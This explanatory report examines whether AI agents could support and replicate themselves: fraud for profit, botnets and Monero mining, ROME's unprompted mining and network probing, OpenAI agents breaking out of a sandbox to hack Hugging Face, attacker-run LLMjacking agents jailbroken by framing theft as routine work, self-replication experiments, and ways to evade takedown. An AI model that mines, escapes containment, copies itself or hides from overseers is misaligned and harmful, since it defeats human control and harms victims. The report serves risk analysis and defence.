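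These obstacles make 5% of the market look ambitious for agents working without people, but they matter less to whether one agent could pay its bills. The small server and MiMo-V2.5 model priced earlier cost about $245 a month together. If an agent stole an average sum and kept only a tenth of it, it would have $13,500, enough for four and a half years. It could fail at almost every attempt and still meet the break-even condition. METR's estimate is more relevant to how large a population of agents could grow.

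### Whether a profit goal leads to crime

Suppose somebody tells an agent only to make as much money as it can. The agent tries honest work, but clients reject most of what it produces, as they would in most projects on the Remote Labor Index. Fraud doesn't require professional-quality work, because it can succeed even if very few recipients believe the message. An agent that compares its options purely by expected income may then choose fraud, even though nobody told it to break the law.

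Agents that can't pay for their servers stop running. If honest work pays too little, agents that cheated will make up a larger share of those still running after a year, even if cheating was rare at the start.

This argument can overlook that an agent caught committing a crime may lose its accounts and its money. In an invented example, fraud brings in $200 a month but carries a 25% monthly risk of losing the agent's whole balance. An agent with $1,000 would lose an average of $250 a month, more than the fraud brings in, so it would do better to stay honest. An agent with $20 would lose an average of only $5. The threat of losing everything is therefore least likely to deter an agent that is about to run out of money, such as an Automaton in its critical tier.

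The main reply is that agents don't choose purely by income. Developers train their models to refuse to help with fraud, and this training still applies when the goal is profit. Andon Labs' trials, in which the company set the goal and the agents chose how to pursue it, give mixed evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date but Gemini 4 Neon did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, which would be illegal for real companies in many countries. These incidents are minor compared with stealing $135,000, but they involved commercial models with their safety training in place. The trial with real businesses could not show whether the agents would turn to spam, because its rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages.

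Safety training also works less well when a single step looks harmless. A model that writes a polite payment reminder may be unable to tell that the invoice is false. An agent's owner can also choose a model with weaker training or, as the AI Security Institute noted, cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight one. Czybik and colleagues generated thousands of phishing emails with open models on their own hardware. The researchers chose that goal, so their study is evidence that such models will write phishing emails on request, not that they will drift into phishing without being asked.

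Unsolicited email is a more likely first step than fraud, because an agent's safety training would be less likely to stop a courteous sales email than a false invoice. In December 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers who had never contacted them. One recipient, Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, complained angrily in public. Sage had told the agents to perform random acts of kindness, and the agents chose to do it by email. These agents had nothing to sell, and an agent that needed customers would have a stronger reason to write to strangers.

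## Botnets and stolen computing power

The hijacked machines in a botnet such as Storm may be home computers, company servers or cheap devices such as cameras and TV boxes. Somebody has infected them with malicious software and controls them over the internet. Their owners still pay for the electricity and the internet connection, so an agent running on them would not have to pay to rent computers.

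A botnet's operator can earn money in several ways:

- Mining: the machines do calculations for a cryptocurrency network, which pays in new coins.
- Spam: the operator advertises its own goods, as Storm's did, or sends mail for paying customers.
- Attacks for hire: the machines send a website so much traffic that it stops responding, and somebody who wants the site offline pays for this.
- Resale of access: other criminals buy stolen passwords or the use of an infected machine. A machine inside a bank is worth far more to them than one in a living room.

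Cryptocurrency mining would suit an ownerless agent best, because it requires no customers. The coins go straight to a wallet, so the agent also wouldn't have to get stolen money out of a bank.

### What a hijacked machine is worth

Criminals often mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine and whose records hide who paid whom. Each miner's computer makes rapid guesses, called hashes, at the answer to a puzzle, and a correct guess earns new coins. Monero's rules release about 432 coins a day. On average, miners share them in proportion to the guesses they make, so a machine's daily income is

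income = (machine's hashes per second ÷ network's hashes per second) × 432 × price of a coin

Suppose a coin is worth $300 and the whole network makes 5 billion hashes a second, roughly the figures for 2025. A home computer that makes 5,000 hashes a second does a millionth of the work and earns 13 cents a day, or $3.90 a month. A TV box might make 100 hashes a second and earn 8 cents a month.

An agent with a small rented server and the cheap MiMo-V2.5 model costs about $245 a month to run. To cover that, it would have to keep 63 home computers mining cryptocurrency, a small number for a botnet. But some machines are worth more to an agent if it runs on them than if it uses them for mining.

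| Hijacked machine | Mining income per month | Other use to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| TV box | 8 cents | Very little by itself |
| Home computer | $3.90 | Runs the agent's program, saving $35 a month in rent |
| Server with one H100 processor | Probably well below $2,000 | Runs a mid-sized model, saving about $2,000 a month in rent |

The last row uses October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. If mining on an H100 paid more than that, people would rent them for mining until the profit disappeared. An agent that broke into an H100 server would therefore normally save more by running a model on it than it could earn by mining.

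Hijacked computers are free to use but have a higher takedown rate (the share of running copies that somebody shuts down in a given time) than rented ones. A hosting company wants to keep a customer who pays and causes no trouble, while the owner of a hijacked computer wants the intruder gone and may notice a slower machine or a higher electricity bill. Security software also looks for mining programs.

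Breaking into a machine also costs money. If owners clean up a share d of the infected machines each day, a machine lasts 1/d days on average. With a daily income of m, it earns m/d before it is lost, and the agent profits only if this exceeds k, the cost of taking the machine over. A step with 50,000 input tokens costs 0.7 cents on MiMo-V2.5, so k is 70 cents if an agent needs 100 steps per home computer. A machine that earns 13 cents a day brings in $1.30 if owners clean up 10% of machines a day, which gives the agent a profit, but only 65 cents if they clean up 20%, which leaves it with a loss.

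Ordinary malicious software doesn't have this problem. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, uses a fixed method and costs almost nothing per infection. An agent that paid for its own inference would do better to use such programs for routine break-ins and the model only for planning and unfamiliar machines. It could also steal inference instead of paying for it.

### ROME

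*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI agent mining cryptocurrency without being told to. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built the agent, ROME, and trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. ROME worked in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to stop its actions from affecting other systems.

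Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers used to train ROME, an AI agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations came back at irregular times over several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs, the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code.

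ROME connected from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, using a type of connection that can let someone at that address get past a firewall. It also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its training. According to *Let It Flow*, ROME was not prompted to do either, and its assigned tasks did not require it.

The matching timestamps and logged tool calls are good evidence that ROME started the traffic, but weaker evidence of why. The developers call the actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but don't say what purpose the mining would have served. In their account of the incident, they don't say how many coins were mined or identify the wallet that would have received them. ROME had learned from about a million code repositories, which may well include mining software, so it could have run a mining program without aiming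 to make money. Its developers were paying for everything, so it had no server bill to cover.

The developers responded by building training tasks with hidden temptations to act unsafely, and examples of an agent completing those tasks safely. Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, which brought the case to wider attention in March 2026, reports that they also tightened the restrictions on the model. Neither the developers nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's request for comment.

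### Agents built by attackers

The agent that the security company Symantec reported on 21 October 2026 was following human orders. Symantec's researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI model server, on the internet. According to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026), attackers mistook it for a real server that summer and sent it their agent's full instructions.

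The agent looks for model servers that their owners have left open and sends its requests there, or it uses stolen access keys to run models on someone else's account. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The victim pays for the computing, and a model company that notices the abuse will ban the victim's account rather than the attacker's.

A person gives the agent a goal, and the model chooses the steps. *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* (Antipov, 2026) describes a mode called Skynet, in which the agent can take up to 100,000 steps in a row without asking anyone. The agent has about 74 tools for finding and attacking computers, stealing data and managing a botnet. To get around the model's safety training, its instructions present stealing passwords and keys as a programmer's normal work.

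On MiMo-V2.5, 100,000 steps at 0.7 cents each would cost $700. The attackers would need 180 home computers mining for a month to earn that back. With a stolen model, almost any income is profit, but the agent depends on strangers leaving their servers open and loses its model whenever one of them notices the bill.

Nobody has confirmed that this agent broke into a real target. The captured history contained three earlier attempts on a legal training site for hackers, where Antipov notes that the agent found nothing it could exploit. The honeypot did not run any of the commands it received. The next day, a separate request delivered a script designed to install a Monero miner, hide it and erase the machine's logs. Symantec therefore has strong evidence of what the attackers wanted the agent to do, but no evidence that it made them any money.

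A month earlier, ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) described a botnet also run by people. Its AI agent breaks into servers through exposed installations of Docker, a program for running software in separate packages, and then spreads to other machines it can reach. The operators send it orders through the messaging app Telegram. Both are operated agents, although their victims supply the computing.

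### Tests of breaking in and copying

The attackers' agents used models that ran somewhere else. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the safety organisation Palisade Research tested whether an agent could take a model with it and so stop depending on open servers. They gave an agent a single prompt that told it to break into another machine and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

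Open-weight models copied their own files, while Claude and GPT models copied the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Air and colleagues exclude runs in which a model refused from their success rates. The rates in the last column include those runs.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
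| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The lower figures better reflect what happens when someone simply gives a model this order, while the higher ones are closer to what an attacker could achieve after finding a wording the model accepts or removing an open model's refusals.

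Copies could repeat the process, though less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of first attacks, 9% of second attacks and 6% of third attacks. The researchers started each later attack from a successful copy. If the attacks were independent, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed at all three. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B completed all three from one prompt, spreading from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

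The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness and no other defences. The researchers had also supplied machines with data-centre processors that could run the model, and a botnet of home computers contains few of these. But the models improved quickly, with Anthropic's going from 6% to 81% within a year. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who considered this improvement the new part of the study.

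A group led by Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, had tested a wider range of models. According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". That prompt doesn't mention copying, so the models had to choose it as a means, but the prompt gave them the goal of survival, so they didn't develop that goal themselves.

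Some of the models that succeeded had only 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues point out that Pan's 2025 work gave the agent direct access to the second machine, and that Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts in that setup. In their own test, where the agents also had to break in, the success rates were 19% and 33%, although the models and tasks were different. Pan has since told Wired that, after a little prompting, models also hack into remote computers and copy themselves there to get more resources.

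### Household devices

Home computers and TV boxes are much more common than servers with data-centre processors, and many have poor security. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic report from 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman argue that small models may be months away from being able to spread across such devices. They ran several separate tests, each covering part of the process.

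The first experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

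At that speed, a 500-token reply takes 21 minutes. The 15 boxes would produce about a million tokens a month, which a hosting company might sell for a dollar or less. Mining Monero instead would earn about $1.20 a month. An agent would need more than 3,000 TV boxes to pay the rent on its server and model.

An agent that ran entirely on hijacked computers would have no bills, so it could break even without earning anything. Its survival would depend only on copying itself faster than people removed it. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double every few days, which is slow for a worm, but no one could shut down all the copies from one central point.

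In the second test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, put an agent on one of them, and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Nolan reports that no other open-weight model completed the process. GLM-5.2 is much larger than the models that fit on household devices. The smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order.

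In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference working on eight of nine types of hardware. This adaptability gives a language model an advantage over an ordinary worm, which can only infect the kinds of machine its author prepared it for. When earlier copies left notes for them, small models' success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

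Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the free operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not shown what its title suggested. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' software started the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. The lack of passwords is the most serious problem, because real devices vary in how well their owners protect them. Zhou and Freeman accept that it makes their results an upper bound, and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

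Kurtzer's objection to the instructions matters less here, because a criminal could give a model the same instructions. The test is therefore relevant to deliberate release even if no model would spread without being told to.

A home test by Saxton suggests how limited the smallest models still are. Saxton ran a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on the computer that controls the house's lights, which has 4 gigabytes of memory. The model read 37 tokens a second and wrote 13. It passed six of eight checks, but also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. At that reading speed, it would need more than 22 minutes to read the 50,000 tokens that the agent in the earlier example sends at every step. An agent on such a board would need far shorter instructions and a far shorter memory.

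### The laboratory incidents and Amodei's warning

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles that measures how well an AI can find and use weaknesses in software. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) explains that OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' safeguards to see what they were capable of, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The models got onto the internet anyway and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased internal model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

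OpenAI's researchers had told the agents to solve hacking puzzles and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. In a separate incident, OpenAI agents used a public wiki to send one another messages. Within about two weeks, three large AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems. In all these cases the company was paying for the computing and could end the test, so the agents were far from supporting themselves.

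In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that Amodei pointed to the Hugging Face attack and described a botnet of AI agents that could do billions of dollars of damage.

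Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagreed that the agents had gone rogue. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do", he told Ortutay. He said the agents had communicated because their training rewarded it, and that the security of the sandboxes was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, called the Hugging Face attack negligence.

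Misra's explanation fits what OpenAI has reported, but it addresses only part of the warning. Companies that build better sandboxes will have fewer accidents of this kind, but the attackers in Symantec's case had no sandbox, and an agent following its training can still do damage on a large scale. The explanation fits ROME less easily because ROME's tasks did not call for mining, though its developers agree with Misra that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

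John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, challenged Amodei's forecast more directly, saying that the capable models need large data centres and that few places in the world could host them. He also said that the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems. Air and colleagues had published such evidence in May, and Zhou and Freeman added more three weeks after Thickstun spoke. His hardware objection still holds for the strongest models. The TV boxes ran a much weaker model, too slowly for most of what Amodei described.

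Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, told Ortutay that an agent might get around the shortage by running at a cloud company. It could either pay for the service or hide its costs among those of a customer who doesn't notice. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as bitcoin. Paying for the service is ordinary self-funding, which has so far failed mainly because agents don't earn enough.

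Neither side has given a probability. Six to 12 months is very short for the whole process. By late 2026 agents had shown most of the separate steps, but under favourable conditions. For Amodei's forecast to come true, they would have to combine those steps against defended machines, at a scale that no experiment has approached.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates several very different events that can all be called "rogue AI". An agent breaks in when it gets into somebody else's system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the environment that was supposed to contain it. In a full escape, the agent would be running somewhere its developers could not switch it off. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, while full escape was still hypothetical, as was "insider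 infiltration", which is less relevant to botnets.

| Case | What people told the agent to do | Broke out | Broke in | Full escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Complete training tasks | Yes | Probed the internal network | No |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Solve hacking puzzles | Yes | Yes, at Hugging Face | No |
| Symantec's captured agent | Find and attack computers | Nothing to break out of | No confirmed case | No |
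| CARBONATO | Operators' orders through Telegram | Nothing to break out of | Yes | No |
| Air and colleagues' test | Break in and copy a model | No | Yes, on prepared machines | No |

An agent that attackers release doesn't need to break out, since nobody is trying to contain it. The attackers could still lose control of it later, for instance if they lost access to the account they use to send it orders. This already happens with ordinary botnets, whose infected machines can keep attacking others after the operator has gone.

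The last column covers only what people have found. Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up with the models' capabilities. The ROME case partly supports this, because the first warning came from a cloud firewall looking for ordinary intruders, and the developers had to match its records with their own before they knew that the intruder was the model they were training.

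## Copying, shutdown and growth in numbers

Once an agent can copy itself, closing its server no longer ends it. In tests, agents have rented machines, installed copies and spread by breaking into other computers, though mostly under easy conditions. How long a population of copies lasts depends on how fast new copies appear and how fast existing ones stop. Qu and colleagues state the condition for Level 3 of their scale, persistence through copying, as

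λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which copies are taken down. While the condition holds, the population survives even though individual copies keep disappearing.

The condition leaves out copies that go broke. Meeting the break-even condition doesn't rule this out, because that condition concerns averages. If λ_broke is the rate at which copies go broke, the population grows only when

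λ_spawn > λ_takedown + λ_broke

In an invented example, each copy makes one new copy every 60 days on average, so the population gains 1.67% a day. Each day 0.5% of the copies go broke. The result then depends on the takedown rate:

| Takedowns per day | All losses per day | Net change per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | +0.17% | Doubles in about 416 days |
| 1.4% | 1.9% | −0.23% | Halves in about 297 days |
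| 2% | 2.5% | −0.83% | Halves in about 83 days |

At 1.4%, the population meets Qu and colleagues' condition but still shrinks. The table also shows that defenders can make this population collapse within a year by finding only one copy in 50 each day.

The 416 days is an average, and a small population can easily die out before it grows. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', a line started by a single copy has a 90% chance of eventually dying out (the loss rate divided by the copying rate, or 1.5 ÷ 1.67). The chance falls to 35% with ten founding copies and to about 0.5% with 50.

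Copying also takes more income than breaking even, so an agent at Level 2 that only just pays its bills will never make a copy. An agent with a small server and the cheap MiMo-V2.5 model costs about $245 a month to run. To make a copy every 60 days and give each one enough money for a month, it has to save $245 in that time. It therefore needs to earn about $367 a month, 50% more than its own costs.

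In reality, the copies do not fail independently. If half of them rent from the same company and that company bans them, the population halves in a day, which undoes 416 days of growth. A rise in the price of a popular model could bankrupt many copies in the same month. Copies that use different hosts and models are safer from such shocks, but each then has to deal with more websites, prices and rules.

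### EternalSeedBox

EternalSeedBox, the Delft system that Dogariu and Pouwelse describe, tests what happens when copies have to pay their own rent. Each copy, or node, is a rented server that shares videos through the file-sharing network BitTorrent. It chooses from a list of about three million videos whose licences let anyone distribute them. The node has a bitcoin wallet and rents its server from SporeStack, a hosting marketplace that takes bitcoin and accepts orders from programs. The node uses no language model.

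Nodes regularly tell one another their balances and how many days of rent they can still afford. Every twelve hours, each node goes through four steps:

1. If it has less than two days of prepaid server time left, it sends all its bitcoin to the richest living node it knows of and lets its server expire.
2. If it has less than 30 days left, it buys enough credit to extend the lease.
3. If it can afford a child, it rents a server, installs the program there and gives the child a new wallet.
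4. Otherwise it waits for the next check.

The rule for having a child looks at what the parent would have left afterwards. It adds up the parent's prepaid days, its hosting credit and its bitcoin, all expressed as days of rent, and subtracts the cost of the child. The remainder must be at least

60 × (1 + caution) days

A node's caution, a number between 0.35 and 0.9, determines how many days of rent it must keep in reserve, from 81 to 114. The first node has a caution of 0.5, so it must keep 90 days of rent. A child starts with 30 days of prepaid rent and 40% of the bitcoin its parent has left after paying for the server. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that a node with average caution needs about 160 days of rent before it can have a child.

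Caution is the only trait that changes from parent to child. The program adds a random amount to the parent's value, typically up to about 0.05 in either direction, then moves the result part of the way back towards 0.5. The designers expected cautious nodes to survive better when money was short and less cautious ones to multiply faster when it was plentiful.

In its present form, EternalSeedBox still depends on an operator. Each running node checks the project's code repository every minute and installs any change without verifying who made it, so whoever controls the repository can rewrite or stop every node at once. A node that is about to shut down and can't find another running node sends its money to the operator's wallet. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to remove the operator's wallet and let users vote on code changes.

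#### A fleet with no income

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the fleet on a single workstation, using a private copy of the bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack that answered the same requests as the real one. Each simulated server was a container, an isolated part of the workstation with its own files and network address. A simulated day took 22 seconds. The program was the one written for real servers, with only its timing changed.

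In one run, the first node received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 days. The first death came on day 49 and the last on day 153. Half of the nodes lived for 90 days or less, and about half of them died when they were 88 to 92 days old, which matches the 90-day reserve a parent must keep.

The size of the original fund explains the whole result. A server costs €98 for 30 days, so €10,000 buys about 102 node-months, enough to run a single node for 3,061 days, or more than eight years, without copying itself. Because the node did copy itself, the fund lasted five months and supported up to 33 nodes at a time.

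By day 25, an observer would have seen the population double about every five days without losing a member. A real fleet could grow just as fast on its developer's deposit, so a rising number of copies is not evidence that an agent supports itself. To find out whether it does, an observer would have to trace the money or wait until the deposit ran out.

#### A fleet with simulated income

The second run started with €1,000 and included income. It lasted 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. Between 40 and 80 nodes were alive for most of that time. Half of the nodes lived for 60 days or less, but a few that got rich early lived for most of the run and had many of the children. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that a fleet can tolerate a high death rate as long as some nodes have money to spare.

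The nodes received far more income than any real business is likely to provide. The overloaded test network lost about half the payments, and the program that paid the nodes did not resend them. To make up for this, Dogariu and Pouwelse set the payouts at ten times the rent. Even after the losses, nodes received perhaps four or five times their rent while they were being paid. No user paid for anything, and the researchers state that the run does not show whether the fleet could earn enough to cover its costs.

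The set-up also kept the size of the population steady. The workstation could not reliably run many more than 60 containers, so the researchers stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 nodes and restarted it when the number fell below 40. The run ended when the workstation crashed.

The total spent on servers, €89,082, would pay for about 27,000 node-days. Dividing the births and deaths by this number gives a birth rate of about 1% a day and a death rate of 0.7%. The simulated hosts never evicted a paying customer, so all the deaths were bankruptcies. EternalSeedBox therefore tests the half of the problem that Qu and colleagues' condition leaves out. Although income was five times the rent and there were no takedowns, the population grew by only about 0.3% a day on average. Pauses in income explain much of the slow growth. If hosts had also shut down 1% of the nodes each day, the population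 would have needed a birth rate of at least 1.7% a day to survive.

### Selection among copies

If copies pass on differences that affect how fast they multiply, some kinds will become more common without anyone choosing them. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection in the second run favoured nodes with low caution. They compared the less cautious half of the nodes with the more cautious half after day 200, to give the values time to spread out.

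| | Less cautious nodes | More cautious nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Births per node per day while income flowed | 0.0294 | 0.0198 |
| Deaths per node per day while income stopped | 0.0066 | 0.0088 |

Less cautious nodes had about 50% more children, as the designers had predicted. Unexpectedly, they also died slightly less often during the pauses. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that the pauses were too short to put nodes with small reserves at a disadvantage.

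The population shares do not show the large increase in less cautious nodes that would be expected if these rates had shaped the population. If children were exactly like their parents, the difference in birth rates alone would multiply the ratio of less cautious to more cautious nodes by about 2.6 over 100 days of income. Dogariu and Pouwelse divided the living nodes into three bands, and on day 450 about 40% were in the low band, 16% in the middle and 43% in the high band. The clearest change was in the middle band, which had held 43% on day 90.

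Part of the discrepancy may come from the pull towards 0.5, which makes the children of incautious nodes somewhat more cautious than their parents on average. Since 0.5 is almost at the border between the middle and high bands, this would weaken the effect of selection, but it should also have refilled the middle band. Chance may also explain the discrepancy, because a few rich nodes had a large share of the children, and their caution could have determined each band's share of a fleet of 40 to 80 nodes. Average caution in the eighth generation was 0.56, higher than in the first node, although that generation had few nodes. One run can't separate these explanations, and the claim that selection favoured low caution remains unproven.

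An agent based on a language model would pass on far more than one number to its copies. Its text files can contain instructions, habits and lists of hosts, and the agent may edit them before copying itself. Qu and colleagues assume that an agent can change its methods but not the main goal its developer gave it. Even if every agent keeps its goal, selection can still change the population, because agents whose methods produce more copies become more common.

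This could well happen where copies share their surplus with the developer. In a hypothetical example, 99% of copies send a fifth of their surplus to the developer and make a new copy every 60 days. Because of an error in their files, the other 1% keep everything, so they make a new copy every 48 days. If both kinds suffer the same losses, the copies that don't pay will make up half of the population after about three years, without any agent deciding to rebel.

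Three years is a long time in this field. A developer who noticed the problem could correct it in the next version, and a criminal who wanted faster-growing agents could design them in a day instead of waiting for errors to accumulate. This kind of selection matters mainly in a population that nobody maintains, and only if it survives for years.

### Copies that help one another

In the examples so far, a population of 1,000 copies grows at the same percentage rate as one of ten. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) examine what changes if copies cooperate. Their model is about agents that get computing power mainly by breaking into systems, but its accounting also applies to agents that rent it. The model counts copies lost because their budgets run out, as well as those lost to detection, shutdown or lost access, so it includes the bankruptcies that Qu and colleagues' condition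 leaves out.

Their growth equation is

τ × dN/dt = N × (κp − μ)

N is the number of active agents, and τ is the time taken by one attempt to add more. The attempt succeeds with probability p, in which case it adds κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same time, a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. A machine or file counts as a member of the population only if it runs an agent that can help add others.

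The population grows when p is greater than μ/κ. If every agent works alone, p does not depend on N, and the agents' individual ability decides whether the population grows. If they share discoveries, a larger group may succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls with size according to

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the measured success rate of a group of size N_ref, and β is the gain from cooperation. This produces a critical size. A group below it shrinks and a group above it grows, even though the agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

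In the researchers' numerical example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but the group still reaches its critical size at about 463 agents. A company that tested 16 agents and saw them fail would have no warning that 500 could replace their losses.

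The critical size depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Putting other values into the same formula gives:

| Gain from cooperation (β) | Critical size |
|---|---|
| 0.0175 | About 13,400 agents |
| 0.035 | About 463 agents |
| 0.07 | About 86 agents |

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. Their evidence that larger groups succeed more often comes from other tasks, such as mathematics and reproducing software. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of only up to 16 agents. They therefore recommend that companies gradually increase group size in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes.

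Their assumption that one success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group suits hacking better than renting. A newly found weakness in a common program could let every agent take over another machine. An agent that finds a host with no identity check can tell the others, but each still has to earn its own rent, and they may compete for the same customers. If they do, cooperation would raise both the copying rate and the bankruptcy rate.

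### METR's threat model

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In a later evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR describes rogue replication as AI systems' ability to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and to prevent anyone from shutting those resources down. An agent that buys a server but loses it a day later meets only part of this description, because it has acquired a resource but not maintained it.

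METR treats rogue replication as one of two developments that could precede an AI takeover, the other being AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks also tracked autonomous replication as an ability that would require safeguards.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, describes rogue replication as producing a population of agents that outlives the task it was deployed for. The organisation believes it has switched off its agents, but some copies keep running and using resources without supervision. The framework places this at the edge of what the organisation can deal with, because no single party can order a shutdown on everybody's machines.

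Fraud on the scale that METR estimated, $100 million a year, would support about 34,000 agents that each spend $245 a month on a small server and MiMo-V2.5. If the agents ran their own large model instead, the same money would rent between 320 and 520 machines with eight H100 processors each. A population could reach that size only if it could grow without being noticed and stopped.

#### Being found

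A larger population is easier to find because it opens more accounts, makes more payments and has more victims. Ten agents on cheap servers look like ten small customers, but an operation that spends $100 million a year is a large criminal organisation, which police, banks and hosting companies all have reasons to look for. The takedown rate would then rise with the number of copies, and growth would slow or stop.

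Crawley and Tanaka's basic model keeps the fraction of agents lost constant, but they suggest extending it so that the fraction rises with the size of the population. In their numerical example, a group of 10,000 would succeed about 28% of the time and needs to succeed 20% of the time to replace its losses. If its size raised its losses by more than about 40%, it would shrink. There would still be a critical size, but there would also be an upper limit on the group's size.

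The agents could respond by splitting into, say, a hundred groups of 100, with separate wallets, hosts and methods. Each group would look small, and police who found one would learn little about the others. Many companies rent out processors, some with hardly any identity checks, and a country that wanted to attract business could keep its rules loose. Police have often reduced the activity of hacker groups without eliminating them. So shutting down every copy might be very difficult, even if governments made a serious effort.

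But groups that share nothing also lose the benefits of cooperation. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, an isolated group of 100 agents would succeed less than 16% of the time and shrink, whereas 10,000 agents working together would grow. A group large enough to grow may therefore be too large to hide. Separate small groups could still persist if each agent were capable enough alone, so this trade-off would offer less protection against better models.

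Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer, but argue that they can't prevent them entirely and that even rare programs can do a lot of harm, as early computer viruses and botnets did. The evidence supports this claim better than the much stronger one that the agents would multiply to tens of thousands, because a few agents could survive on an unusual source of income or a careless host, while a large population would need many of both.

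#### Competing with lawful firms

Even a population that avoided the police would have to compete with companies that do the same work legally. Those companies pay lower bulk prices and don't lose their servers to takedowns. Dogariu and Pouwelse calculate that storing a terabyte for a month with EternalSeedBox would cost €241, about ten times the commercial price, because each node rents a small server at the retail rate.

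They answer that the fleet would serve people whose files other companies refuse to host, and who would therefore pay more. A rogue agent doesn't have to outcompete lawful firms if it does work they won't do. It could commit crimes, for example, though it would then have to compete with human criminals. There may also be few customers with files that nobody else will host.

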